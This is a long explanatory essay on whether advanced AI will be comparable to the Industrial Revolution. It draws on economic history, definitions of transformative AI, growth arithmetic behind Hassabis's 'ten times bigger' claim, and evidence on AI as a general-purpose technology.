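# Comparing AI with the Industrial Revolution, and the range of outcomes from utopia to catastrophe

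## The Industrial Revolution and the people who compare AI with it

The Industrial Revolution was the change from an agrarian to an industrial economy. It began in Britain, and historians conventionally date it from about 1760 to 1850. Before it, most people worked the land and lived little above subsistence. Over the generations that followed, average incomes and population grew together, which no earlier society had sustained for long. Many researchers, economists and heads of companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) say that advanced AI could change the world at least as much as industrialisation did. The comparison reassures some of them and alarms others, and the futures they describe range from general abundance to human extinction.

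### What changed in Britain

The Industrial Revolution began with cotton. In the early eighteenth century British families spun and wove at home, often under contract to a merchant who supplied the raw material, and it took four to eight people at spinning wheels to supply one weaver with yarn. John Kay's flying shuttle, patented in 1733, doubled a weaver's output and made the shortage of yarn worse. James Hargreaves's spinning jenny of 1764 eased the shortage by letting one worker run eight or more spindles at once, and as many as 120 on later models, but its yarn was weak. Richard Arkwright's water frame made stronger thread but needed a water wheel to drive it, so workers had to come to the machine, and the factory system in cotton began. Britain imported 2.5 million pounds of raw cotton in 1750. Its textile industry used 52 million pounds in 1800 and 588 million in 1850.

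Ironmasters replaced charcoal with coke, a much cheaper fuel made from coal, which also allowed larger furnaces. Most early mills ran on water power, so they stood in the countryside beside fast-flowing rivers. From 1781 the coal-fired steam engines of Matthew Boulton and James Watt let owners build mills away from rivers, and Manchester, with neighbouring Salford, had more than 50 mills by 1802. Country people moved to such towns in large numbers and worked to the factory's timetable. By about 1840 the new methods had spread to continental Europe and the United States.

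A French envoy used the phrase "industrial revolution" as early as 1799, and Arnold Toynbee's lectures of 1881 made it popular in English. Some historians, including John Clapham and Nicholas Crafts, have since objected that the changes were too gradual to be called a revolution. The growth figures give this objection considerable support, but interpreting them requires knowing what the earlier economy was like.

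Economists call the pre-industrial economy Malthusian, after Thomas Malthus, who described its mechanism in 1798. If a better plough raises the harvest, families eat better, more of their children survive, and after a few generations more people are working the same fields. Each extra worker adds less grain than the one before, so output per head falls back towards its old level, and the larger population is about as poor as earlier generations were. The mechanism also works in reverse. A plague leaves the survivors with more land each, and wages stay high until the population recovers. In the strictest version, the "iron law of wages", pay always returns to subsistence level.

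In *When Did Growth Begin?*, Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2025) estimated productivity growth in England from 1250 to 1870, allowing for these swings in population. They found no growth before 1600, growth of 2% per decade from 1600 to 1800, and growth of 5% per decade from 1810 to 1860. Productivity takes about 350 years to double at 2% per decade and about 140 years at 5%. These rates are tiny compared with the cotton figures because an industry can grow tenfold and still make up a small part of the economy. According to Kishtainy (2025), in *A New Industrial Revolution?*, Crafts found that steam's gains came only after 1830 for the same reason.

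Total output grew faster than productivity did. In a 2021 working paper, Bouscasse and colleagues attribute much of the acceleration in output growth to the falling importance of land in production. This matters for the Malthusian account because land was the one input that a growing population could not increase. They also find that population growth lowered wages only weakly, so English wages could stay above subsistence for long periods even before industrialisation. England was therefore only loosely Malthusian. Still, the long-run change is clear. According to a Hoover Institution essay on the same research, the vast majority of people in the early nineteenth century lived in what would now count as extreme poverty, compared with less than 10 percent today.

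### Three meanings of "Industrial Revolution"

People who say "AI will be another Industrial Revolution" can mean at least three different things, and what would count as evidence depends on which one they mean.

Some people who make the comparison are thinking of the steam engine, a source of power that one industry after another learned to use. In their view, AI would be a similar tool for mental work. *AI Can Be Analogous to Steam Power* (Simos, Konstantis and colleagues, 2022) takes its title from a line in the journal *Science* to the effect that AI will help people with intellectual labour as steam helped them with manual labour. This version of the comparison holds if most industries adopt AI and get more done with it, even if the economy keeps growing at its usual pace.

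Others use "the Industrial Revolution" to mean a particular period in Britain, lasting roughly a century, when new towns grew and old trades were ruined. In a talk that McDowell (2026) published for Stanford's business school, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, describes a change ten times as large and ten times as fast, taking a decade instead of a century. Used this way, the comparison implies that AI will bring some years of upheaval that eventually end, but it leaves open what kind of economy people will live in afterwards.

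In its most ambitious form, the comparison means that AI will permanently move the world economy to a new rate of growth. In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Holden Karnofsky (2016) credits the agricultural and industrial revolutions with "fundamental, permanent changes in the nature of civilization". Open Philanthropy, the grant-making organisation for which Karnofsky was writing, has suggested that the eventual impact of the Industrial Revolution may have been "essentially guaranteed by 1810", when most of the world had yet to feel it. By the same reasoning, developments in AI could determine its eventual impact long before that impact appears in economic statistics.

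People use "industrial revolution" in different senses and arrive at different counts. Kishtainy lists three so far: steam, electricity and information technology. The slogan of a "fourth industrial revolution", which Klaus Schwab of the World Economic Forum took up in 2015, continues that list of technologies. Karnofsky counts two great transitions in about ten thousand years, farming and industry, without listing electricity separately. Adding AI to Karnofsky's list therefore claims much more for it than adding it to Kishtainy's.

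### Who makes the comparison, and why

The comparison is almost as old as the electronic computer. In *Cybernetics*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener wrote in November 1947 that the first industrial revolution had devalued the human arm, because no labourer could live on a wage low enough to compete with a steam shovel. The modern one would "devalue the human brain, at least in its simpler and more routine decisions". He thought that skilled scientists and administrators might survive it, as skilled carpenters and dressmakers had survived the first, but feared that the average person would have nothing left to sell that anyone would pay for. He took this warning to the American labour unions, where one or two senior people in the Congress of Industrial Organizations listened sympathetically but could do nothing further. Wiener returned to the subject in *The Human Use of Human Beings*, in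 a chapter called "The First and the Second Industrial Revolution".

His vocabulary then went out of fashion. Simos and colleagues examined around a hundred articles on computers and automation from three science magazines and two newspapers, published between the early 1960s and 2020. Until the late 1980s the writers mostly spoke of a "post-industrial" society, in which information would matter more than the production of goods. Talk of a new industrial revolution became dominant only later, and by the 2010s writers were using it mainly to reassure. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen told *The New York Times* that most people had jobs that had not existed a hundred years earlier, and that the same would be true in another hundred years. A minority disagreed, including Lawrence Summers, the former US Treasury secretary, who said he no longer believed that automation would always create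 new jobs. Simos and colleagues side with the minority and criticize the reassuring articles for playing down what sets AI apart from earlier machines. Their sample is small and comes from five English-language publications, so it is better evidence of how press coverage changed than of what economists or the public believed.

Karnofsky used the comparison when deciding where a funder should put its money. For each cause, he asked which developments in history had mattered most and whether anything in that cause could compare. Usually nothing could, but he thought AI might. He gave at least a 10% chance that "transformative AI", meaning AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or greater than, the agricultural or industrial revolution, would arrive within twenty years. He used the historical record only to show that changes this large can happen, since two already had.

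Geoffrey Hinton (2025), in *AI Is the Next Industrial Revolution*, is closer to Wiener. Hinton, a computer scientist whose research on neural networks helped make today's AI possible, calls AI perhaps "comparable to the Industrial Revolution, but happening on a much faster timescale". He expects it to replace most jobs that consist of mundane intellectual labour, and the resulting inequality to feed violent populism. He also fears that people will be unable to control systems much smarter than themselves, a danger the steam engine did not pose. Wiener gave no date for the devaluation of the brain, and 78 years later Hinton still described it largely as yet to come, which is some reason for caution about the timing.

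Hassabis wants people, especially economists, to prepare. He told his Stanford audience that he is always a little astounded when economists are sceptical and ask where AI shows up in GDP, because he thinks they should already be planning. As the head of an AI company, he has an obvious interest in making the technology sound momentous. He came close to acknowledging this when he said that ulterior motives, such as raising money, may be behind some of the industry's messages.

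Economists use the comparison to support both pessimism and optimism about AI, sometimes within one article. Kishtainy recalls the hand-loom weavers of Manchester, many of whom worked eighteen-hour days for collapsing wages, and then the engineers and telephone operators whose jobs later technologies created. He concludes that governments now have means of steering technology that they lacked in the early nineteenth century. The *Introduction to “The Economics of Transformative AI”*, which opens a volume of papers from a September 2025 conference, uses the comparison to call for more economic analysis. It first describes perhaps the most consequential economic transformation since the Industrial Revolution, and a few lines later calls it perhaps the most significant that humanity has ever experienced. The second claim is stronger because it ranks the transformation above the Industrial Revolution.

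### The form of the argument

All of these people argue from analogy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* gives the form in three steps:

1. S is similar to T in certain known respects.
2. S has some further feature Q.
3. Therefore T plausibly has Q too, or some feature similar to Q.

S is the source, the familiar case, which here is industrialisation. T is the target, the new case, which here is an economy with advanced AI. Both premises can be true and the conclusion false, so an analogy can support its conclusion but not prove it.

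Steam and AI both do work that employers used to pay people to do, and many industries can use them. One difference is that steam replaced muscle. Another is that AI is arriving in a world far richer than Britain was in 1760. Feature Q can't yet be counted as a likeness or a difference, because nobody knows whether AI has it.

The strength of an analogy depends on how relevant the similarities are, not only on how many there are, as two of the encyclopedia's examples show. In 1785 the philosopher Thomas Reid observed that the other planets orbit the sun and turn on an axis, as the Earth does, and that several have moons. He thought it not unreasonable that they were inhabited too. In 1934 the pharmacologist Schaumann noticed that a new compound, meperidine, was chemically similar to morphine and made mice curl their tails into an S, which only morphine had done before. He guessed that it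 would also have morphine's narcotic effects, and tests on animals and then on people showed it to be an effective painkiller. Reid could list more similarities, but Schaumann's were much more closely connected to the feature he was inferring. The philosopher Mary Hesse called similarities between the two cases "horizontal" relations, and connections within one case, such as that between a drug's structure and its effects, "vertical" ones.

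Wiener's argument has both a resemblance and a connection. The resemblance is a machine that does the job for less than a person can live on, and the connection is competition, which drives down the price of manual labor and would do the same to the price of routine thought. The argument that new jobs will appear because they always have is weaker as it stands, because it leaves out what made them appear. Neither argument requires an engine and a computer program to look alike. Gentner (2025), in *Analogy*, defines an analogy as a similarity in which the same system of relations holds across different elements, whether or not the elements resemble one another.

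In the third step, "plausibly" can mean that the similarities make the conclusion more probable or, in a weaker sense, only that the conclusion deserves investigation. Karnofsky's historical argument requires little more than the weaker sense, but Hassabis needs much more because he specifies how many times larger and faster than the Industrial Revolution the change would be.

People put five different features in the place of Q:

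- Size: industrialisation changed how almost everyone lived and worked, so AI will change it as much or more.
- Speed: steam took decades to spread through the economy, so AI will take decades too, or, in the rival version, a change of the same kind will arrive in a fraction of the time.
- Growth: industrialisation raised the rate at which output grows and the rate stayed up, so AI will raise it again.
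- Distribution: British output per worker rose for decades before wages followed, so the owners of AI will gain first and many workers will wait or lose.
- Eventual benefit: industrialisation left most people's descendants far better off, so AI will do the same in the end, however hard the transition.

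## What "transformative AI" means

Anyone who claims that AI will change the world as much as industrialisation did needs some idea of how much that was, and of what would count as matching it. Karnofsky's short definition of transformative AI takes the agricultural and industrial revolutions as its yardstick and requires that the AI "precipitates" a change at least as large. He conceded that the wording left a great deal to judgment, and added a more detailed definition that AI can meet in any of three ways:

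- It can do everything that human scientists do, without their help, to develop some other technology that goes on to drive a transition of that size.
- It can perform, unaided and at about the cost of employing people, the tasks that in 2016 made up most of the world's full-time jobs or more than half of all wages.
- It is itself the main driver of such a transition, as very advanced surveillance or autonomous weapons might be.

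Only the condition about jobs and wages can be used as a test without first deciding how large the agricultural and industrial revolutions were. But it describes what a system can do, and Karnofsky says only that a system that meets it would quite likely bring about a transition on that scale. The transition might not happen if, for example, a government kept the system out of most workplaces.

According to Open Philanthropy, most people who come across the short definition understandably confuse it with the "fourth industrial revolution" they have heard AI may bring. That slogan usually refers to a much smaller change. Open Philanthropy illustrates the difference with a chart of six measures of human empowerment and well-being over recorded history. The measures changed much more after the first Industrial Revolution than after the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution, the world wars,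 or the "second" and "third" industrial revolutions. A fourth revolution the size of the second or third would therefore fall far short of the definition.

*The Myth of the Fourth Industrial Revolution* accepts the second and third industrial revolutions as real but denies that a fourth is under way. It uses a different standard, with five criteria: a technological revolution, a transformed labour process, changed relations at work, new forms of community, and social and economic change across the world. These criteria specify the kinds of things that must change but set no minimum size, so someone could hold that AI meets all five and still think Karnofsky's claim wildly exaggerated.

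### Levels of transformation

Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, compare four definitions of transformative AI and find all of them somewhat ambiguous. Allan Dafoe, for example, defines it as advanced AI that could lead to "radical changes in welfare, wealth or power", which leaves open what counts as radical. They consider Karnofsky's comparison with history more specific, but say it is still unclear what kind of change would be "comparable to the industrial revolution".

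Their remedy is to separate three properties of a change. It may be practically irreversible, meaning that no group could undo it even with the will, the knowledge and the resources. It may be broad, touching most important parts of life, or confined to one domain. And it may be more or less extreme. From these they build three levels:

| Level | What it requires | Historical parallel |
|---|---|---|
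| Narrowly transformative | Practically irreversible change, mainly in one domain | Nuclear weapons and warfare |
| Transformative | Practically irreversible change in most important aspects of life | Electricity, the internal combustion engine |
| Radically transformative | The same breadth, and change extreme enough to show in measures of human progress and well-being | The agricultural and industrial revolutions |

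The labels are easy to confuse. Karnofsky's "transformative AI" corresponds to their radically transformative level, while their plain "transformative" level is close to what people mean by a fourth industrial revolution. Other writers have since adopted less demanding definitions than Karnofsky's. Convergence Analysis, a research group, defines transformative AI as AI that causes significant, irreversible changes broad enough to affect all of society, a standard that electricity would have met. The Centre for Future Generations' *Beyond the AI Hype* reviews the competing definitions and adopts Dafoe's. Ben Garfinkel similarly distinguishes "revolutionary" technologies from the wider class of general-purpose technologies.

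The three levels show what kind of change a speaker means, but they only partly resolve the objection that prompted them, because they set no threshold for "extreme". The top level also uses a different kind of example, since the Industrial Revolution was a period in which many technologies spread at once, while electricity is a technology. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone acknowledge that no single invention, including steam, is widely agreed to have caused change on that scale. They suggest AI may be an exception because it is less one technology than a method that produces a cluster of them, such as language processing, computer vision and robot learning.

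### Effects and abilities

"Transformative AI" refers to effects on humanity's well-being, as the Alignment Forum's *Transformative AI* points out. Writers often use the term interchangeably with human-level AI or superintelligence, but such terms describe abilities. Karnofsky lists the definitions of these that were current in 2016. High-level machine intelligence can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, can perform any intellectual task that a human can. Superintelligence, in Nick Bostrom's definition, greatly exceeds human performance in virtually every domain of interest.

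AI could be transformative without matching people at every task. Karnofsky imagines a system that reads the scientific literature, proposes hypotheses and designs experiments well enough to speed up technological progress as much as the Industrial Revolution did, though it might be useless at most other jobs. Convergence Analysis gives the hypothetical examples of a specialised AI that transforms energy production and ends poverty, and a totalitarian state that uses AI to defeat its rivals and then stays in power indefinitely.

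Human-level AI could also exist for some time without transforming society. Convergence Analysis distinguishes when developers create such a system from when society changes, because companies must first deploy it and people must reorganise their work around it. Steam power took about half a century after Boulton and Watt's engines to have a large effect on growth.

Definitions of transformative AI don't always separate effects from abilities. Karnofsky's condition about jobs concerns what AI is able to do, and Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone define each of their levels by a technology's potential to cause change. Two forecasters could agree about every future event and still date the arrival of transformative AI decades apart, if one dates it from when a system can do most work and the other from when living standards have visibly changed.

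### Measuring the Industrial Revolution

In *How big a deal was the Industrial Revolution?*, Luke Muehlhauser tried to quantify the historical benchmark. He began it as an investigation for Open Philanthropy and finished it as a personal project. He listed what he took to be the main components of human well-being, looked for a measure of each with estimates going back to about 1000 BCE, and plotted the results up to 2000.

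| Measure | Before industrialisation | Afterwards | Basis of the early figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life expectancy at birth | 25 to 30 years | About 36 years higher by 2000 | A gently rising line that stands for historians' general view |
| Income per head, in 1990 international dollars | 90 to 200 | 300 in 1850, 679 in 1900, 6,539 in 2000 | Estimates by the economist Bradford DeLong |
| Extreme poverty | Nearly everyone | A continuous fall in the share of people | No precise estimates before 1820 |
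| Energy use per person | A very slow rise | A steep rise from just after 1800 | Estimates by the historian Ian Morris for the leading regions of East and West |
| War-making capacity | Below 0.2 points until 1600 | 250 points for the West in 2000 | Morris's scores, again for the leading regions |
| Share of people living in a democracy | Close to zero | A steep rise from 0.69% in 1800 | Zero by assumption, since the ratings start in 1800 |

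Muehlhauser includes war-making capacity, an odd item in a list about well-being, as a proxy for technological power in general. He reasons that a society able to fly bombs across the world in hours can move people and goods just as fast.

All six curves run nearly flat for millennia and bend sharply upward between about 1800 and 1880. Life expectancy may have varied by 5 years before industrialisation, and then it rose by about 35. The highest income before industrialisation was little more than twice the lowest, and by 2000 income was more than thirty times that earlier high. Muehlhauser finds no other transition in recorded history that comes close. The agricultural revolution might have come close, but it happened before written records.

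The lines are flat partly because of how Muehlhauser drew the chart. He had no continuous early data for life expectancy, poverty or democracy, so he filled the gaps with smooth lines or zeros. Morris's two series leave out most of the world, and Muehlhauser expects global energy figures would show a gentler bend. Still, better data could hardly remove the contrast. All the regional estimates he found for pre-industrial life expectancy are below 45 years, and every one would have to be badly wrong for it to rival the modern level.

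The missing measures are a bigger problem. Muehlhauser could not find long-run data on happiness, trust or community, and he gave up trying to chart slavery. He thinks it is hard to say whether happiness would show the same bend, because people adapt to their circumstances and may have done so in the past too. The curves show that people became far healthier, richer and more powerful, but they don't show that life improved thirtyfold or sevenfold.

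He also assumes, for convenience, that the Industrial Revolution was the main cause of all six bends, which he calls "quite plausibly wrong, and certainly hard to prove". The assumption matters for the definition of transformative AI because "precipitates" is a causal word. If democracy or longer lives owed more to politics or medicine than to industry, a transition comparable to the Industrial Revolution would be smaller than the six curves together suggest.

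### Electricity, the internet, nuclear weapons and extinction

Electricity falls below the threshold in Karnofsky's definition. It reached almost every part of life, and a society that lost it now would probably suffer mass deaths, but Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone find no sign that electricity alone changed measures of well-being as much as the Industrial Revolution did. One could reply that much of the rise in income and life expectancy came after 1900 and depended on electricity. That reply has some force, and the comparison depends heavily on whether we credit the Industrial Revolution with everything that later grew out of it. Karnofsky's definition works only if we do, because world income per head was still only 300 dollars by 1850.

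The internet is an even weaker candidate. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone group it with the computer among the general-purpose technologies of a wave that began around 1980. Muehlhauser's data series end in 2000, too early to show much of its effect. *Are We Living in the Middle of an Industrial Revolution?* (1997) notes that *The Economist* had argued a year earlier that the age might be comparable to the Industrial Revolution. To match it, the six curves would have had to bend again as sharply as they did after 1800, but Open Philanthropy's chart shows no such bend for the "third" industrial revolution.

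Nuclear weapons greatly increased destructive power, but life expectancy and income kept rising much as before. In figures that Muehlhauser takes from Morris, a single Soviet missile of 1966 could carry more than thirty times the explosive power of all the bombs the United States dropped on Germany in the Second World War. So far, then, nuclear weapons have been transformative only in the narrow sense of sharply changing one trend. A large nuclear war could be transformative in Karnofsky's full sense, and the difference would depend entirely on how people used the weapons.

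An AI that caused human extinction would easily meet the definition. A supernova that destroyed all life on Earth would set all of Muehlhauser's measures to zero, and he counts it as a transformative change in the negative direction. Convergence Analysis's examples of transformative AI include one that a malicious person uses to create a virus that kills nearly everyone. Such a system would not need general intelligence or wide use in the economy.

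It is hard to say how bad a catastrophe short of extinction would have to be to count as transformative. Muehlhauser estimates that the Black Death killed about 9.7% of the world's population, and that the First World War and the 1918 influenza together killed about 4.1%. Neither disaster lastingly changed any of the curves. He would begin to worry seriously about a reversal if 15% of humanity died within three decades. That threshold, which he calls somewhat arbitrary, is roughly four times the combined toll of the war and the influenza. In his view, a global dictatorship could qualify with far fewer deaths.

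The definition therefore specifies how large a change must be, but not whether it is good or bad. Karnofsky's list of other potentially transformative developments includes extremely cheap clean energy as well as pandemics and worst-case climate change. An AI that ended poverty and disease would meet the definition, as would one that killed everybody. When Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI within twenty years at 10% or more, he was not predicting whether people would be better off.

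A catastrophe could undo the gains on all six of Muehlhauser's measures, but some of them have less room to improve. Fewer than a tenth of the world's people now live in extreme poverty, so that share cannot fall again by as much as it has fallen since 1820. Another 36 years of life expectancy would take the world average past 100, whereas a universal cure for cancer would add only 2.83 years in the United States. Income, energy use and war-making capacity have no such ceiling. A second transition for the better would have to show up mainly in those three measures, or in things like happiness, for which there is no long-run data.

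### "Ten times bigger, ten times faster"

Hassabis goes further than Karnofsky and puts a number on the comparison. *AI Will Be '10 Times Bigger Than the Industrial Revolution'* (Crouse, 2025) reports an interview with *The Guardian* in which he predicted change "10 times bigger than the Industrial Revolution, and maybe 10 times faster". At a summit in India in February 2026, he spoke of roughly ten times the impact, in a decade rather than a century (The New Indian Express, *World approaching a 'Threshold Moment' in AI with Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)*, 2026). He used the same formula on a podcast, introducing it with "I sometimes quantify AGI as" (The Decoder, *Deepmind CEO Hassabis says AGI will hit like ten industrial revolutions*).

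A quantity needs a unit, and the obvious one to try is income per head. Suppose that income doubles over a stylised industrial century, which takes growth of about 0.7% a year. This is a fair round figure: English productivity growth of 5% per decade compounds to some 63% in a century, and DeLong's world income figures more than tripled between 1800 and 1900. A person who starts on 10,000 pounds a year could then fare in very different ways over Hassabis's decade:

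| What happens in ten years | Income at the end | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| The century's doubling, once | £20,000 | About 7% |
| Ten times the century's percentage gain, so 1,000% instead of 100% | £110,000 | About 27% |
| Ten doublings in a row | £10,240,000 | 100% |

At 7% annual growth, income doubles in a decade instead of the stylised century, so the change is ten times faster but no bigger. There are two ways to make the change ten times bigger as well. One is to multiply the 100% gain by ten, and a 1,000% gain over a decade requires growth of about 27% a year. Because growth compounds, an economist might instead count doublings, and ten doublings in a decade multiply income by 1,024, which requires growth of 100% a year. If the benchmark is an industrial century in which income triples rather than doubles, the same three calculations give about 12%, 36% and 200% a year.

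Taken literally, a change ten times as large at ten times the speed takes just as long as the original, so ten doublings at 7% a year would take a century. Hassabis rules this out when he says "a decade instead of a century". If the change is ten times as large and takes a tenth of the time, it is a hundred times as fast.

He explains only the length of time in the formula. None of these statements mentions income, output or a growth rate, and "impact" could equally refer to scientific knowledge or the number of lives affected. They rule out the 7% case, at least if impact means income, because that case omits the claim that the change will be bigger. They give no reason to prefer 27% to 100%, although economists often use 30% a year, which lies between the two, as the threshold for explosive growth.

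Hassabis's other remarks suggest that he uses the multiple for emphasis. *Abundância ou catástrofe?* (2026), an article in the Brazilian magazine Exame, reports on a July 2026 essay in which he wrote that AGI's impact would be perhaps ten times that of the Industrial Revolution, and also that AGI most resembled the discovery of electricity or fire. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone rank electricity a level below the Industrial Revolution, so the two comparisons imply very different impacts. In the essay, Hassabis looks forward to an era of abundance and warns of nuclear and biological dangers, but he doesn't apply the factor of ten to either.

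## AI as a general-purpose technology

Electricity, which Hassabis has also compared with AGI, is a standard example of what economists call a general-purpose technology. Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg introduced the term in the 1990s, arguing that a few such technologies drive growth for whole eras. They gave these technologies three characteristics:

- Many sectors of the economy use them.
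- They keep improving, so users get more for the same money.
- They prompt further inventions in the sectors that use them.

*Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) explains why these characteristics matter by contrasting the light bulb with the dynamo, the machine that generates electric current. Light bulbs helped people see their work and avoid accidents, so output per hour rose as employers installed them. Once every workplace had bulbs, the gain remained but they added no further growth. The dynamo kept prompting new inventions, each of which raised output per hour until its own effect levelled off. Because these rises overlapped, growth stayed high for longer. Wladawsky-Berger (2018) traces both the assembly line and the home-appliance industry to cheaper electric power and better motors.

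### AI on the three criteria

*The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2026) applies the criteria for a general-purpose technology to generative AI, meaning programs such as ChatGPT that produce text, code or images.

Estimates of the share of firms using AI differ by a factor of five. The US Census Bureau put it at about 17% in March 2026, while the consultancy McKinsey reported 88% in November 2025. Baily and colleagues think much of the gap comes from which firms were surveyed. The Census Bureau surveys a representative sample of 200,000 American firms, very few of them large, whereas McKinsey hears mostly from big corporations. The results of worker surveys also depend on the question asked. Gallup found that half of American workers had used AI at work by the end of 2025, but only 13% used it daily. Use is heaviest in the information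 sector, where 31% of job advertisements mentioned AI skills in May 2026, against 7% across all sectors. AI has therefore reached most kinds of work, but few workers depend on it yet.

The evidence of improvement is stronger. Baily and colleagues exclude gains that came only from spending more on computing, since productivity rises only when the same spending achieves more. AI still improved quickly by that standard. A $349 graphics chip from 2007 could perform 0.3 trillion calculations a second, and a $299 chip from 2024 could perform 15.1 trillion, so the price of a given amount of computing fell by about 98%. Better algorithms also halved the cost of training a model of a given size roughly every eight months through 2024.

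Baily and colleagues' first example of a further invention is ChatGPT, which made an existing model easy to use. They also point to coding assistants, software that connects AI to robots, and "agents" that carry out a series of steps towards a goal, such as booking a patient's appointments and filing the insurance claims. But AI companies developed many of these products themselves. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's criterion is about invention in the industries that buy the technology, so a hospital or insurance office redesigned around AI would be better evidence.

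Baily and colleagues reported "substantial evidence" in September 2025 that generative AI is a general-purpose technology. They call the evidence "suggestive" in the 2026 peer-reviewed version. That word seems more accurate, because few firms outside the information sector have yet reorganised around AI.

### Garfinkel's two-step claim

If AI is a general-purpose technology, it belongs with electricity and the computer, whose effects were much smaller than those of the Industrial Revolution. In *The impact of artificial intelligence*, Garfinkel (2023) argues that AI is beginning to emerge as a general-purpose technology. If so, history suggests that it will bring broad economic, military and political change, but gradually, and at different times in different places. He also argues that if AI eventually replaces human labour in most domains, it would be a "revolutionary" technology, and the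 closest precedents would be the Industrial Revolution and the Neolithic Revolution, when people took up farming.

Evidence for the first step does little to support the second. Electricity satisfies all three criteria, yet people still do most of the work in an electrified economy. Even if a survey found that every firm used AI, we wouldn't know from that whether AI was replacing staff or helping them. Garfinkel's condition concerns what is left for people to do, which the usual adoption figures don't measure.

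His two steps may also imply different speeds. The slow spread of earlier general-purpose technologies is good evidence about AI as a tool that people must learn to use. It is weaker evidence about AI that could replace those people, because no earlier technology replaced workers across most of the economy.

### Steam, electricity and computing

Steam is the best-documented case of a slow payoff. Crafts (2004), in *Steam as a General Purpose Technology*, estimated how much steam added to the growth of British output per worker. His method, growth accounting, counts two kinds of gain. The first comes from giving each worker more steam power, and equals the growth of steam power per worker multiplied by the share of national income that went to owners of steam engines. The second comes from supplying the power more cheaply.

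Much of the delay in steam's effect on economic growth came from engines' small share of national income. Between 1760 and 1800 steam power per worker grew by 4.3% a year, but engines earned only 0.1% of national income. Multiplying the two gives a contribution of about 0.004 percentage points to annual growth. Between 1870 and 1910 steam power per worker grew slightly more slowly, at 3.9% a year, but engines earned 2.2% of national income, so the contribution was about twenty times as large.

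Crafts then added railways and steamships and compared the totals with similar estimates for American computing and telecommunications:

| Technology | Period | Percentage points added to annual growth in output per worker |
|---|---|---|
| Steam, Britain | 1760–1800 | 0.01 |
| | 1800–1830 | 0.02 |
| | 1830–1850 | 0.20 |
| | 1850–1870 | 0.41 |
| | 1870–1910 | 0.31 |
| Computing and telecommunications, United States | 1974–1990 | 0.68 |
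| | 1991–1995 | 0.87 |
| | 1996–2001 | 1.79 |

Steam's contribution peaked about a century after James Watt patented his engine in 1769. In 1830, water wheels still supplied as much power as steam. Watt's engine burned 12.5 pounds of coal an hour for each horsepower. Only the high-pressure engines of the mid-nineteenth century cut that to 5 pounds and made steam cheap enough for many more uses.

Crafts estimates that steam took about 80 years to deliver its main gains, and he cites the economic historian Paul David's figure of about 40 years for electricity in the United States. Computing had a large effect much sooner. The economist Robert Solow had joked that computers were visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics, but Crafts suggests the real puzzle was why people expected so much of them so soon.

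His estimates leave out gains that spilled over into other industries. He thinks including them would make steam's effect look even later, but the comparison between the size of steam's effect and computing's is less certain. Computing's early start did not guarantee a long boom. Krugman (2026), in *AI and the Pitfalls of Innovation*, says its productivity gains petered out disappointingly early and warns against treating electrification as the only precedent.

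### Rebuilding the factory

The full benefits of engines and motors also depended on changes in the businesses that used them. David's study of electric motors is the standard example. In a factory run on steam, one engine turned a system of shafts, and belts carried the motion to the machines. The machines had to stand where the belts could reach them, even if the work called for a different order. Some owners replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor and kept the shafts and belts, which saved some energy. They gained more when they gave machines their own motors and could lay out the building to suit the flow of work. That meant redesigning or replacing factories that still ran well, so few owners did it quickly.

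Kishtainy finds that computing also required firms to reshape their administration. In the University of Sussex's *AI’s emergence does not guarantee a raw deal for workers*, Crafts says AI could quite plausibly follow the same course.

Reorganisation also distorts the statistics while it is going on. Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson call the resulting pattern the "productivity J-curve". Take a firm with 100 workers and sales of $10 million a year, or $100,000 per worker:

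1. The firm adopts AI and assigns ten workers to redesign its procedures, clean up its records and train everyone else. Sales fall to $9 million.
2. Statisticians still count 100 workers, so measured productivity drops to $90,000 per worker. The ten have produced something valuable, a better-organised firm, but nobody sells it and the statistics don't count it as output.
3. The ten return to their ordinary jobs, and the new procedures raise sales to $12 million. Measured productivity jumps to $120,000 per worker.
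4. Part of that jump is a return on the earlier investment. Since the statistics never recorded the investment, they credit the whole gain to productivity.

Measured productivity is too low at first and too high later, so on a graph it dips and then climbs in a J shape. The theory explains how AI could already be doing more good than the figures show, but does not establish that AI is doing so. A firm whose reorganisation fails also reports $90,000 per worker in the first year, so a dip alone is not evidence that a rise will follow.

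### "AI as Normal Technology"

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, apply this history to AI as a whole and expect its transformative effects to take decades. They count electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies too, so the term doesn't mean minor. They see AI as a tool that people can and should keep under control, and reject the idea that it is something like a separate species.

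One argument begins with the difference between a capability and a product. A language model that can write code isn't much use to most people until someone builds it into an editor, and testing the model doesn't show whether the editor will be useful.

They also distinguish having access to a product from using it. ChatGPT's "thinking" models reason at length before answering. Almost a year after their release, fewer than 1% of users chose them on any given day, according to *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), a companion to the essay. The share of American doctors who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose only from 11% in 2023 to 12% in 2024. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides based on the essay, Narayanan notes that about 40% of American adults used generative AI but that it took up only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

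Such a barrier can also fall quickly, as it did with the thinking models. According to the same companion piece, their use rose dramatically once OpenAI released GPT-5, which chose automatically when to use them. Having to select them from a menu was apparently all that had stopped many users.

Organisations and safety requirements are harder to change. A doctor who relies on AI remains liable for malpractice and bound by professional codes, and regulators control medical devices. Air traffic control still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, although the problems caused by not modernising it are obvious. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that more capable AI does not remove these limits, because the limits lie outside the AI. They add that AI often speeds up parts of a job that earlier software had already made fast, while the slow parts stay slow.

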